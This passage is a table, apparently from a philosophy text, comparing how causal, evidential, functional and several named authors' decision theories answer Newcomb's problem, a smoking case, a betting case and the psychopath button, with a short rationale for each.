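|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Smoke | Bet 1* | Press* | Suzie can't control P; Paul starts out expecting to refrain |
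| EDT | One box* | Smoke* | Bet 2 | Refrain* | Introspection reveals the desire to smoke, but not what the demon predicted or whether Paul is a psychopath |
| Gallow | Two boxes | Smoke | Bet 1* | Refrain* | Suzie can't control P; Paul's choice is evidence about his character |
| Kment | One box* | Smoke* | Bet 2 | Refrain* | The past and the laws settle the choice; the desire to smoke screens off the act |
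| Functional decision theory | One box* | Smoke | Bet 2* | Press* | The prediction and P depend on the agent's procedure, but Paul's character doesn't, and he thinks he is probably not a psychopath |
| Price | One box* | Smoke* | Bet 2* | Refrain* | The choice is still evidence after the agent has considered everything else, except in the smoking case |
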